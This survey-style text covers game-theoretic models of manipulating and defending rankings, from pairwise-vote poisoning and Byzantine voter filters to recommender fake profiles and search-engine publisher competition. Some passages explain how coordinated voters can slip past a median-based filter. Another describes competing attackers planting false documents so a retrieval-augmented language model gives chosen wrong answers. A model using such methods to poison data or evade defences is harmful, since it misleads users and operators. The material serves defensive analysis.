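Two players each choose a number. Player 1 wants the numbers to be equal, and player 2 wants them to add up to 1. Each player's loss is finite and convex in their own choice, and there is no uncertainty. If they must choose whole numbers, they can't both succeed, so one of them always has a reason to change their number and no equilibrium exists. If fractions are allowed, both choosing ½ is an equilibrium.

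Without the upper limit, an equilibrium can also fail to exist. If a player's loss falls by 1 with every comparison it selects, all three conditions hold, but the player has no best choice because selecting one more comparison always lowers its loss.

Both problems come from the proof. The first step, which is correct, adds up the two players' worst-case losses, evaluating each player's new action against the other's old one. A pair of actions is an equilibrium exactly when it minimises this sum against itself. The next step, inferring from the finite values that a minimum exists, is invalid when the choices are unlimited. The last step applies Kakutani's theorem on a space of all real vectors, which is convex but not compact and contains fractional actions that the players don't have.

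Liu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Distributionally robust equilibrium for continuous games*, study players who also build sets of distributions from partial information and decide before the uncertainty resolves. But their players choose from continuous ranges, where a convexity condition makes sense. One way to repair the 2024 theorem is to move to that setting, with fractional comparisons, an upper limit on their number, and losses that are continuous in both players' actions.

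The other way is to keep whole votes and let each player choose its action by lottery. *Robust game theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) covers games in which the players don't know their exact payoffs and prepare for the worst ones. Such a game has an equilibrium if it is finite and the set of possible payoffs is bounded. Each player's worst-case payoff is the minimum of functions that are linear in its own probabilities, so it is concave and Kakutani's theorem applies. The 2024 attacker already has a maximum number of insertions at each step, so a similar limit for the ranker would make the game finite.

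Aghassi and Bertsimas also compare this equilibrium with the stricter ex post equilibrium, in which each choice remains a best reply whatever the payoffs are. An ex post equilibrium may not exist. In the earlier example with ten honest votes still to come, the attacker needs two false votes for a tie if A gets five of the honest votes, and six if A gets seven. If the attacker pays for each false vote, no single number of votes is best in both cases, but it can still prepare for the worse one.

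*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) adds a number between 0 and 1 for the level of uncertainty, where 0 gives the ordinary game and 1 gives the full set of possible payoffs. The existence of an equilibrium follows from standard results, so one can exist whether the players know almost everything about the coming votes or very little. An operator therefore cannot tell from its existence how much the uncertainty matters.

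### Payoffs that jump at a tie

The fitting loss changes smoothly with the votes, but an item's rank can jump. Suppose the attacker gains 1 if B comes strictly first, loses 0.1 per flip, and may flip fractions of a vote. In the 6-to-4 example, exactly one flip gives a tie, so the attacker needs slightly more than one. It has no best reply, because for any amount above one flip, a smaller amount would also put B first. If a tie counts as a win for B, the best reply is exactly one flip, so whether an optimal attack exists depends on how ties are counted.

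The 2024 model has the same problem. Ma and colleagues call the players' losses continuous, but they define them on whole-number vectors. These are isolated points, so every function on them is continuous, even one that jumps. Their attacker's objective includes the number of pairs in the wrong order. If A leads by two votes and stays first in a tie, that number is 1 after one or two false votes for B, and 0 after three. A convex function with the same values at one and three votes could be at most ½ at two. The losses the paper later uses therefore fail the convexity condition of its own theorem.

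If votes must be whole and their number has an upper limit, the game is finite, so it has a mixed equilibrium even without continuity or convexity. Requiring whole votes can eliminate a pure equilibrium, but with the upper limit it guarantees a mixed one even when payoffs depend on rank. If votes can be fractional and payoffs depend on rank, a different theorem is needed to prove that an equilibrium exists.

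Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published an existence theorem for games with discontinuous payoffs in 1986. Roughly, a mixed equilibrium exists if three conditions hold. First, the payoffs jump only where the players' choices stand in a particular relation, such as a tie. Second, the sum of the payoffs does not drop suddenly in the limit, although one player's loss at a tie may be another's gain. Third, a player who suffers from a jump can avoid it by moving slightly to one side.

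A contest for first place meets these conditions. Item A leads item B by two votes. The ranker can add votes for A and the attacker can add votes for B, and each added vote lowers that player's payoff by 0.1. Each player values having its own item first at 1, and A stays first in a tie. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If B wins, the attacker could have won with slightly fewer votes. If A wins and the attacker added votes, the attacker would have done better adding none. If the attacker adds none, the ranker's best response is to add none, but the attacker could then gain 1 by adding slightly more than two votes, which would lower its payoff by little more than 0.2.

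In the mixed equilibrium, each player adds no votes with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the attacker adds a number of votes drawn uniformly between 2 and 10, and the ranker adds a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 8. An attacker who adds x votes in this range wins with probability x/10, but adding them reduces its payoff by x/10, so its expected payoff is 0 for every x. A ranker who adds y votes wins with probability (y + 2)/10, but adding them reduces its payoff by y/10, so its expected payoff is 0.2 for every y. B comes first 48% of the time.

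Philip Reny gave a more general condition in 1999, called better-reply security. It requires that, for any pair of choices that is not an equilibrium and any payoffs the players could approach by moving towards that pair, at least one player has an alternative that earns them strictly more, even if the other player's choice changes slightly. If this holds, the sets of choices are compact and convex, and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own choice, an equilibrium exists without lotteries. In the contest for first place, the attacker's payoff is not quasi-concave, because adding too little to win uses resources for no gain and is worse than adding either nothing or enough to win.

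### One equilibrium or several, and how to find it

Having several equilibria does little harm in a zero-sum game, because they all have the same value and each player can choose its strategy from a different one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 6 votes to 4, and the attacker may flip three votes. It can flip two of A's wins over C, which creates a cycle, or one vote in each pair, which makes every pair a tie. Both data sets are in equilibrium with scores of zero for A, B and C, so the ranker doesn't need to know which one to expect.

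If the players' interests are not exactly opposed, the ranker may prepare for one equilibrium while the attacker plays another, and the result need not be an equilibrium. Michael Brückner, Christian Kanzow and Tobias Scheffer therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. In the static prediction games they studied in 2012, a learner chooses a model while an opponent changes the data, and neither sees the other's choice. Each player minimizes a loss on the model's predictions plus a penalty. The learner's penalty grows with the size of the model's parameters, and the opponent's grows with the size of the changes to the data.

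Their game has an equilibrium if the sets of choices are compact and convex, both losses are convex and smooth, and both penalties are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. For uniqueness, they add conditions on how the players affect each other:

- The two losses must have the same curvature at every prediction.
- The product of the weights on the two penalties must exceed a bound. The bound is higher when the examples matter more to both players, and lower when the slopes of the two losses nearly cancel, as they do when the players' interests are almost opposed.
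- Either both players must attach the same importance to each example, or the opponent's penalty for changing one example must not depend on its changes to the others.

Their opponent changes the features of examples, whereas an attacker on a ranking changes the number of votes, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly. But a penalty has a similar effect in the 6-to-4 example. Let the attacker pay cs² for s flips, so that its best reply to a gap of d is s = d/c. Together with the ranker's d = (1 − s)/5, this gives exactly one equilibrium for every positive c:

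s = 1/(5c + 1) and d = c/(5c + 1).

If c is 1, the attacker flips a sixth of a vote and the gap is 0.17. If c is 0.1, it flips two thirds of a vote and the gap is 0.07.

If the players take turns making best replies, they converge to the equilibrium when c = 1 but not when c = 0.1. With c = 1, the attacker flips 0.2 votes in response to the clean gap, then 0.16, then 0.168, and each round reduces the distance from the equilibrium to a fifth of what it was. With c = 0.1, the attacker flips two votes towards B, then two towards A, then six towards B, and the distance doubles each round until there are no more votes to flip. The equilibrium is unique and easy to calculate directly in both cases, but best replies converge to it only if c is above 0.2.

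An equilibrium can be hard to calculate. Finite zero-sum games reduce to linear programmes, which computers solve efficiently, although the programme can be enormous if it lists every data set an attacker could produce. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg, Christos Papadimitriou and others showed in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. The ranking game is not zero-sum if the attacker only wants a chosen item on top and the ranker only wants a good fit. If the ranker simply applies HodgeRank to whatever data arrive, the attacker can move first and solve its own optimisation problem without looking for an equilibrium.

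## What a ranker can do when it expects an attack

In the three models so far, the ranker never chooses its ranking rule. A ranker who expects an attack can announce its rule first, as the leader in a leader-follower game.

Suppose an attacker may flip up to 50 of 1,000 votes between A and B. The ranker announces that it will name a winner only if the lead exceeds 100 votes, and otherwise publish no order. Each flip changes the lead by two, so the attacker can't give the less popular item a lead of more than 100, and the ranker never names the wrong winner. No rule with this guarantee can name a winner more often, because a lead of 100 or less could come from honest votes that were tied or favoured the other item. The attacker can still stop the ranker from naming a winner. If the honest votes favour A by 600 to 400, 50 flips cut the lead to 100 and the ranker publishes nothing.

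If R(w) is the ranking that a rule R produces from the votes w, a guarantee of this kind has the form

error of R(w) ≤ ε for every w within the attacker's budget.

A worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants or knows, and even if the attacker makes mistakes. A Nash equilibrium only describes how an attacker with one particular aim would behave against a ranker who expects the attack. In a zero-sum game, the ranker's equilibrium choice also caps the ranker's loss, but in the 2021 model that loss is the fitting loss, which can be low even when the ranking is wrong.

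### False results on some of the pairs

With many items, honest comparisons can expose false ones. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) worked out how many false ones a ranker can tolerate. They assume that honest votes follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge for each compared pair, labelled with the share of the pair's L comparisons that one item won. The attacker knows the graph and the true strengths, and can add edges, delete them or change their labels to anything. Its budget limits how many edges it can alter, regardless of how many votes each edge represents. To separate the effects of the attack from those of chance, Agarwal and colleagues first let L grow without limit, so that honest labels equal the true win probabilities.

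In one example, five items have strengths in the ratio 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and the attacker wants to promote the first two. Voters have compared seven pairs, three of which match one of the first two items with one of the other three. The attacker changes only those three labels, so that they fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The other four labels still fit because the ratios within each group are unchanged. The item that was weakest now ranks second, and a check for inconsistent votes finds nothing because all seven labels agree perfectly with the new strengths.

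A cut divides the items into two groups, and the edges that cross it join one group to the other. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a ranker can identify the true strengths if and only if honest edges outnumber false ones across every cut. To see why, take any false set of strengths and put the items whose strengths it exaggerates most in one group. An edge between this group and the rest can fit the true strengths or the false ones, but not both, and most of these edges fit the true ones because they are honest. If at least half of the edges across some cut are false, the attacker can make them all fit the same false strengths, as in the example, and the ranker can't tell which edges are honest.

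The shape of the graph therefore matters as much as the amount of data. If the items form a ring, each with two opponents, one false edge is enough to defeat every rule. Agarwal and colleagues found cuts this weak in two real data sets, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos. An operator can strengthen such a cut in advance by asking for more comparisons across it.

When voters compare all pairs of n items, the limit on corruption is a quarter of each item's edges. If the items are split into two halves, about half of each item's edges cross to the other half, so an attacker who may corrupt a quarter of each item's edges can corrupt half of those that cross. Less even splits are harder to overturn. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the same limit holds with high probability when voters compare randomly chosen pairs, provided that the average number of opponents per item is a large enough multiple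 of log n.

Their algorithm looks for contradictions around cycles. Under the model, the odds that i beats j are γ_i/γ_j, so multiplying the odds around a cycle gives 1. For example, if the odds are 2 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 1/6 for C over A, the product is 1. If the attacker changes the last label to 1, the product becomes 6, so at least one of the three labels must be false. The algorithm uses a linear programme to give each edge a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The programme makes the total of all scores as small as possible, while requiring the scores around every inconsistent short cycle to add up to at least 1 and limiting the total at each item. The ranker then deletes the most suspicious edges and applies a spectral method similar to Rank Centrality. The error is at most proportional to √(log n / L), the same rate as without an attack.

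The proof allows a false share of at most log d / (125 log n) of each item's edges, where d is the average number of opponents. This share is never more than 1/125, so the proof allows no false edges for an item with fewer than 125 opponents. In tests with 50 items, which had about eight opponents each, the guarantee therefore covered no corruption. Agarwal and colleagues made a random half of the items look much weaker and raised the corruption rate from 5% to 25%. Even without the guarantee, the algorithm's error stayed flat until the rate became large, while the errors of two standard methods rose steadily.

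### Absolute errors instead of squares

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their theorem about cuts does not itself provide an efficient algorithm. For exact honest labels, however, a standard robust fit reaches the same limit. Let y_ij be the logarithm of the observed odds that i beats j, and choose the scores that minimise

Σ |y_ij − (θ_i − θ_j)|.

If we raise one group of items by t from their true scores, each honest edge between the group and the rest adds t to the sum of absolute errors, and each false edge lowers it by at most t. If honest edges outnumber false ones across every cut, the sum always rises. Any other change to the scores is a combination of such moves, so the true scores are the only minimum. This fit can also be computed as a linear programme.

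It also tolerates random error. Suppose voters compare all pairs and the attacker corrupts at most a share f of each item's edges. By the same argument, the average error in the gap between two scores is at most 2/(1 − 4f) times the largest random error in any honest y_ij. At f = 10%, the factor is 3.3.

The fit must treat each pair as one measurement. If it treats every vote as a separate measurement of 1 or −1, the best-fitting gap in the 6-to-4 example is 1, and two flips change it to −1. The absolute loss then does worse than HodgeRank, whose gap moves only from 0.2 to −0.2.

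Robust losses are less precise on clean data. With normally distributed errors, a median, which minimises absolute error, needs about 57% more data than an average for the same precision. Huber's loss is a compromise that squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones. At its usual setting, given in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), it is 95% as efficient as the average and so needs about 5% more data. That paper also notes that the theory often requires symmetric contamination, with false values as likely to be too high as too low. An attacker who promotes B violates this assumption because the false values favour B.

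### Malicious voters

Counting false pairs makes sense if the attacker controls only some of the pairs. But if a few fake accounts each vote once on every pair, every pair has false votes. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022), count voters instead. Some of their voters are honest, and the rest are Byzantine, a computer science term for participants who may behave in any way. The Byzantine voters know the honest votes, the true strengths and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. But the ranker decides in advance which voter answers which questions.

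Rank Centrality has no protection against such voters. Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of voters always pick the weaker item, then for some true strengths the error does not shrink to zero as the data grow. They also prove that no algorithm can be reliable once half the voters are malicious. If half vote as though A were best and half as though B were, the votes look the same whichever half is honest.

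On a single pair, a fake vote looks like an honest one. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, the ranker therefore asks each voter to compare an item with many opponents. Against eight opponents as strong as the item, an honest voter gives it four wins on average, and seldom none or eight. As long as most voters are honest, the median number of wins stays close to the honest average, and the ranker removes groups of voters whose counts are too far from the median. An attacker could keep the total normal by adding wins against some opponents and withholding them against others, so the filter repeats the check for every way of assigning plus and minus signs to the opponents. With d opponents there are 2^d ways, so a faster version splits the opponents into groups of about log₂ n.

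For the faster version, the relative error of the strengths is at most

480 b^(5/2) × max(log n / k, √(log log n / log n)),

where b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest and k is the number of voters per pair. This holds if honest voters have a majority by a fixed margin and k is a large enough multiple of log n. The bound does shrink to zero, but with b = 2 it falls below 1 only when n is a number with about 60 million digits. Datar and colleagues themselves calculate that, with fewer than about 10²¹ items, their theoretical thresholds might remove nobody. They used stricter thresholds in their simulations, so they didn't test quite the algorithm they had analysed.

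The simulations had 200 items, 100 voters per pair and four simple attacks. When about 30% of voters always picked the weaker item, Kendall's τ for Rank Centrality fell close to 0, no better than a random order. The filter helped against every attack. The filtered ranking did worst when all malicious voters followed one random order, but even then its error was only about half that of Rank Centrality.

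None of these attacks tried to get past the filter, although doing so can be easy. In the simulations, the filter worked with groups of seven or eight opponents. For groups of eight, it removed voters who were more than 3.8 wins from the median if there were at least five of them among the 100 voters. If ten voters give an item all eight wins against equally strong opponents, the median stays at four and the filter removes them. But if 30 voters do the same, they typically raise the median to five. They are then three wins above the median, so the filter keeps them, and the item's share of wins rises from 50% to 65%.

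*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) reports tests of RankGuard, a defence for computers that learn to rank from their users' clicks and exchange the resulting models. Alongside three standard attacks, the tests include an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and the victim's model and search history, and optimises a poisoned model against them. This attack is meant to find an upper limit on what attackers can do, but a better optimiser might exceed that limit.

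### Limits on each voter and worst-case fitting

A ranker who cannot recognise malicious voters can still limit their influence. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) calls a rule L-Lipschitz resilient if discarding any one voter's input changes each score by at most L. Ten malicious voters can then move a score by at most 10L, however they vote.

For two items, adding the penalty 10d² to HodgeRank's loss makes the gap d equal to (wins − losses) / (votes + 20), so one added vote moves it by less than 0.05. A new item with three fake wins and no losses gets a gap of 0.13 instead of 1. On honest data, the penalty reduces the gap for 6 wins to 4 from 0.2 to 0.07, but the gap for 600 to 400 only from 0.2 to 0.196. Two flips can still put B first in the small example, because the penalty shrinks the gap without changing its sign.

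*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) sets a similar limit on each comparison by having users state their preferences on a bounded scale. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, limits each voter's influence in the scoring system described in *Solidago* (2022). Tournesol combines users' scores by taking a quantile, and changing that quantile greatly changed the rank of some videos on divisive topics, such as eating meat. A robust rule can therefore change the ranking even when every user is honest.

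Limits per voter work only if accounts are hard to create, since a hundred fake accounts, each limited to moving a score by L, can together move it by 100L. This is a problem for public leaderboards of language models, which *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes as vulnerable as long as they rely on the Bradley-Terry model.

A ranker can defend itself with the same distributionally robust fit that the 2021 attacker used to plan its votes, by drawing the uncertainty set around the votes it receives. With two items and a set that allows for k flipped votes, the ranker may report a tie, but it will never report the wrong order unless the attacker flips more than k votes. For longer lists, the method limits the loss on the honest votes but does not guarantee the order those votes would give. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) connects this approach to Huber's work.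 For estimating a single value, Huber's estimator can match the worst-case precision of the distributionally robust method and is easier to compute, but it can give a wider range than necessary on particular data.

The defences differ in what they require of the attack and in what they cost when there is none.

| Defence | Assumption about the attack | Cost on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-error fit to pairs | Honest pairs are a majority across every cut | Less precise scores |
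| Pruning pairs | False pairs are few and contradict honest ones | May delete honest pairs whose results form cycles |
| Filtering voters | Most voters are honest and answer assigned questions | May remove honest voters with unusual tastes |
| Limits per voter | The attacker has few accounts | Pulls together the scores of items with few votes |
| Distributionally robust fit | Changes stay within a known distance | Turns close results into ties |

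### Later work on recovery

The limits of a quarter of each item's pairs and half of the voters are exact, so later work cannot raise them without changing the assumptions, but it can improve the algorithms or cover other kinds of data.

*CURATRON* (2024) cleans the preference data that developers use to align language models. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the log-odds that item i beats item j are u_i − u_j, where u_i is item i's score, so every column in the table of log-odds is a combination of the same two columns. The method splits the observed table into one with this structure and one that is mostly zeros and contains the false results. It can recover a good ranking when the number of false results per item is proportional to the number of items, and it also identifies false results.

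*Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) assumes that any comparison involving a "bad" item may be false, while all others are correct. Without comparing every pair, its algorithm puts all the items in the right relative order except for slightly more than three per bad item. With five bad items out of 100, about 85 items are in the right relative order. Real votes also contain random mistakes, which this model excludes.

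Two other papers relax the assumption that chance alone decides which pairs voters compare. In *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024), an adversary sees a random comparison graph and can add any edges to it. In *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (2026), each pair has its own probability of being compared, which can be anything above a minimum. The comparison results are honest in both models, so these papers address uneven data collection rather than false votes.

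### Must a guarantee restrict the attacker?

Ma and colleagues (2024) object that work such as that of Agarwal and colleagues restricts the attacker to limited changes on particular families of graphs, and so provides no defence against "unregulated attackers". This criticism is fair for the pruning algorithm, which needs a random graph and very few false pairs, but less fair for the theorem about cuts, which applies to every graph and to an attacker who knows the true strengths.

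Any defence must also assume some limit on the attacker. An attacker who can rewrite all the votes can defeat every rule that treats items alike by swapping two items' names, so failing to withstand such an attacker is not a weakness of any particular defence.

The attack papers show that false votes can manipulate the rankings produced by common methods without defences. Ma and colleagues showed this for HodgeRank and Rank Centrality. Yao and colleagues showed it for maximum likelihood, where a limited number of strategic voters could change the ranking sharply once they exceeded a small budget. But Ma and colleagues did not test their attacks on a ranker that prunes pairs or filters voters, so their results don't show how well such defences would work.

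The remaining disagreement is about which limits real attackers stay within. In the 2024 simulation, the attacker added wins for its favourite over the other items, especially the two that had ranked above it. If it altered more than a quarter of the favourite's nine pairs, it exceeded the limit for recovery from false pairs, even if fewer than half of all votes were false. That attacker could choose which pairs to vote on, whereas Datar and colleagues' ranker assigns them. If the pairs among the ten items had been assigned at random, only about 60 of the attacker's 300 false votes would have involved the favourite.

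## Recommender and search systems with several attackers

On a shopping site, every seller has a reason to promote its own item, so a ranker may face many attackers at once. Suppose again that A beats both B and C, and B beats C, all by 6 votes to 4. The sellers of B and C each want their own item ranked first, and either can succeed alone.

| Flips by B's seller | Flips by C's seller | HodgeRank scores of A, B and C |
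|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13, 0, −0.13 |
| Two of A's wins over B | None | 0, 0.13, −0.13 |
| None | Three of A's wins over C | −0.07, 0, 0.07 |
| Two of A's wins over B | Three of A's wins over C | −0.20, 0.13, 0.07 |

If both attack, B comes first and C's seller has used three flips to finish second. The rival sellers also help each other, because every win that C's seller takes from A makes it easier for B to pass A. No two players' interests are exactly opposed, so the minimax theorem no longer applies. Having only one first place to share out keeps the total payoff constant, but this doesn't restore the theorem, because any two-player game becomes constant-sum if we add an idle third player who receives whatever the other two lose.

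Moving first can also make a rival's attack easier. If C's seller makes its three flips first, B's seller can then take first place by flipping one of C's wins over B, instead of the two flips it would have needed without C's attack. To stay first despite that reply, C's seller needs four flips, for example two of A's wins over C and two of B's wins over C.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much attackers hinder one another. They studied systems in which a language model writes answers from documents that a search program retrieves. Each attacker planted false documents in the searchable collection, not the training data, to promote a different wrong answer to the same question. The strongest of seven attacks succeeded 87% of the time alone and 58% of the time against rivals. The success rate of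 the second strongest fell from 84% to 12%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since four attackers who want different answers can't average more than 25% success if the system gives only one. The changes in the attacks' ranking are more informative. AdvDecoding succeeded 49% of the time alone, compared with 74% for one version of PoisonedRAG, but beat it when the two competed directly. CorpusPoison beat both of them in direct contests, but finished below both when the number and mix of rivals varied. Chen and colleagues rank the attacks with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each attack a single strength and so can't show that its success depends on which other attacks are present.

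Attackers interfere with each other only if their aims conflict. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, a 2024 paper on image classifiers, each attacker taught the classifier to respond to a different hidden mark, and the classifier learned all of them at once. One attack that altered a single pixel failed on a set of traffic signs when used alone, but succeeded over 90% of the time when used alongside the others.

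### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Many recommender systems suggest items that people with similar histories liked. An attacker can exploit this with fake accounts. If 50 fake customers buy both a popular tent and a lamp the attacker sells, the system may start recommending the lamp to real customers who bought the tent. This is poisoning in the full sense because the system learns from the false purchases.

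*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) describes several fixed recipes for fake user profiles, including random, average and bandwagon attacks. These profiles tend to resemble one another and can form clusters, which makes them easier to detect. Later methods compute the profiles by solving a leader-follower problem with the attacker as leader.

Some models give the recommender a more active part. *Adversarial Recommendation* (2018) describes a repeated game between a recommender and a generator of fake users, whose interests are not exactly opposed. The generator has a limited number of profiles and must make them look like real users. The recommender is unaware of the attack, so it keeps fitting its model to whatever data arrive and doesn't choose a defence. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) trains an attack and a defence against each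 other, and the resulting attack moves items further up the list than one trained without the game. Both methods are numerical, and a better attack after training is not evidence that the players have reached an equilibrium.

These models have only one attacker. If a second lamp seller creates 60 fake tent buyers, the first seller's 50 accounts may be wasted. *Planning Data Poisoning Attacks on Heterogeneous Recommender Systems in a Multiplayer Setting* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes a game between sellers in which one attacks first, planning for the attacks its opponents will make in response. The recommender learns from purchases or ratings, from links between users and from links between items, so a seller can poison several kinds of data.

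Yeh and colleagues search numerically for a Stackelberg equilibrium, the solution of a leader-follower game. They replace the recommender with a differentiable approximation, then use gradients to estimate how a change in the leader's plan would affect the recommendations and the opponents' replies. The search doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists, and it can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

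Against one opponent, the method raised the average predicted rating of the attacker's item by up to 10.6% over earlier attacks. It raised the hit rate, the share of cases in which the item appears among the top three recommendations, by up to 11.4%. Typical gains were smaller, and results against one opponent are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a market with dozens of sellers.

### Publishers who compete for several queries

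Website owners have long tried to rise in search results by editing their pages. This is closer to evasion than to poisoning, because it changes the pages that the search engine ranks rather than the data it learned from. But many owners are competing for the same few places, and researchers have proved when this competition has an equilibrium.

*Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) studies n publishers who each write one page and compete for m queries. Each publisher divides the page's emphasis among the queries, in shares that add up to at most 1. The page's score for a query rises with the emphasis on that query until that emphasis reaches p, then falls, as it might if the engine penalises pages that repeat keywords too often. A publisher's payoff is the number of queries for which its page ranks first, with ties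 shared.

With one query, every publisher gives it an emphasis of p, and nobody can do better. With several queries, there may be no equilibrium in which each publisher settles on one page. Suppose two publishers compete for three queries and more emphasis always helps, so p = 1. Either publisher can copy the other and get half of the three queries, so at an equilibrium each must have a payoff of exactly 1.5. But either can also get 2 by giving up the query that the rival emphasises most and using the spare emphasis to win the other two, so no such equilibrium exists. For example, a page with a third on each query loses to (½, ½, 0), which loses to (0.6, 0, 0.4), which loses to (0, ½, ½), and so on.

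An equilibrium returns if the peak is at ½ or lower. At p = ½, both publishers can choose (½, ½, 0). Neither can beat the other on the first two queries, because both pages already have the highest possible score. A publisher who moves some emphasis to the third query gains half a query there and loses half a query elsewhere. In general, an equilibrium exists if and only if

p ≤ 1 / max(⌈2m/n − 1⌉, 1),

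where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The condition always holds if there are at least as many publishers as queries. With two publishers and ten queries, it requires p to be at most 1/9.

Even when an equilibrium exists, publishers may not find it. Nachimovsky and colleagues give this sequence of best replies for two publishers, three queries and p = ½.

| Step | Publisher 1's page | Publisher 2's page | Queries the mover wins |
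|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | |
| Publisher 2 moves | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | All three |
| Publisher 1 moves | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | First and third |
| Publisher 2 moves | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | Second and third |

The last row is the starting position with the publishers swapped and the first and third queries swapped. Repeating the moves with both swaps applied leads back to the start, so the publishers can keep editing forever.

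Nachimovsky and colleagues ran competitions with 84 students to see how people behave. The students wrote pages of up to 150 words on 30 topics over ten rounds. Each topic had three queries and five competitors, some of them bots that used GPT-3.5. The students saw the previous round's pages and rankings but not the ranking method. This was either a neural ranker or an older method that combined nine features of each page. Some competitions allowed generative AI tools.

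Losing pages gradually became more like winning ones. Students who could not use AI tools stayed closer to the previous round's pages than those who could. Of the 44 prompts collected from students who used AI tools, 24 contained a winning page. Under the older method, about two thirds of the pages that won at least one of the three queries won all of them, compared with fewer than 9% under the neural ranker.

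The winning pages also kept changing, unlike in an earlier competition with one query. Nachimovsky and colleagues see a similarity to their theorem, but the theorem can't explain the changes directly, because their model always has an equilibrium with five competitors and three queries. The students also earned points for second and third places, and neither ranking method had the single peak that the model assumes. The pages may have kept changing simply because the students were trying to find out what an unfamiliar ranker rewarded.

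### An order that keeps changing

If there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, some publisher can always gain by editing its page. A user who repeats a search may then find a different page on top, even though their needs are the same and no page has become more useful. A mixed equilibrium doesn't remove the problem, because publishers would choose their pages at random and the top result could still change.

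The pages can still be good. At least four of five judges considered more than 93% of the students' pages relevant. But some of the editing effort is wasted from the user's point of view, and the order among relevant pages depends on who edited last.

Editing costs can cause instability even with a single query. In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) give each publisher an original page and a cost for changing it. The page's content and the user's need are both points in space. Suppose two publishers start at 0, the need is at 1, and moving to x costs λx². The engine ranks the closer page first, which is worth 1 to its publisher, and a tie is worth ½ to each.

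If λ is above ½, no pair of pages is an equilibrium. If two publishers tie short of 1, either can win by moving slightly closer to 1. If they tie at 1, each gets ½ − λ, which is negative, so either would do better at 0. If one is ahead, the loser does best at 0, where it avoids the penalty for moving. The winner then does best as close to 0 as possible without reaching it, but there is no smallest position above 0. If λ is ½ or less, both publishers at 1 is an equilibrium.

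### Ranking rules designed for stability

Madmon and colleagues remove the sudden jump at a tie by sharing out first place according to relevance. Their linear rule gives publisher i the probability

1/n + a (average distance of the other pages from the need − distance of page i),

where distance is squared and a is at most 1/n. In the example with a = ½ and λ = 1, both publishers move to ⅓ and stay there. This is each publisher's best choice whatever the other does, because the rival's position adds to its payoff or subtracts from it without changing which page is best.

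The linear rule makes the contest a potential game, meaning that a single function rises by exactly as much as any publisher gains from changing its own page. Since this function has an upper limit, publishers can make only finitely many improvements larger than a given size. Improvements of that size therefore eventually stop, whatever order publishers move in and even if they don't choose the best edit available.

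The drawback of the linear rule is that it weakens competition. A page's chance of coming first is never more than 2/n, so the best of ten pages gets at most 20%. A softmax rule, which makes each page's chance proportional to e^(−β × distance), can favour the best page more strongly. The game settled under this rule in almost every simulation, but Madmon and colleagues also found an example in which four successive improvements lead back to the start.

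In *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2024) keep the ordinary ranking rule but let the engine add fixed pages of its own. They point out that publishers who divide their emphasis among queries are playing a version of Colonel Blotto, a game from 1921 in which commanders divide their troops among battlefields. In the example with two publishers, three queries and p = 1, the engine could add the pages (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, ½). A publisher would then need an emphasis of at least ½ on any query to win it, assuming it wins ties against the engine's pages.

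The publishers can then choose (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½) and get 1.5 queries each. Neither gains by outbidding the other on the second query, because it would have less than ½ left for any other query. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that the engine never needs more added pages than there are publishers. If every query has the same threshold, best replies also converge. The added pages never rank first at this equilibrium.

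Search engines also try to avoid showing many versions of the same page. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two methods that build the ranking from the top down, favouring pages that add something to those already chosen. The first, xQuAD, rewards pages for covering aspects of a query that higher pages have neglected. If the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average, every publisher's best choice is the same page at that average, so the ranking is stable but has no diversity. If they are not symmetric, a game with three publishers may have no equilibrium.

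The second method, xMMR, rewards pages for differing from those above them. This guarantees an equilibrium with different pages for two publishers, but not for three. Reinman and colleagues restore equilibrium by using the publishers' payoff as the ranking score. The first publisher picks the page with the highest score, the second picks the best page given that choice, and so on. Nobody can gain by deviating if ties go to the earlier publisher, a higher place is worth more, and lower pages don't affect a page's payoff. The xMMR version of this rule also guarantees that the equilibrium pages differ. However, the engine must know what publishers gain from each place, and the model assumes that users gain the same amount.

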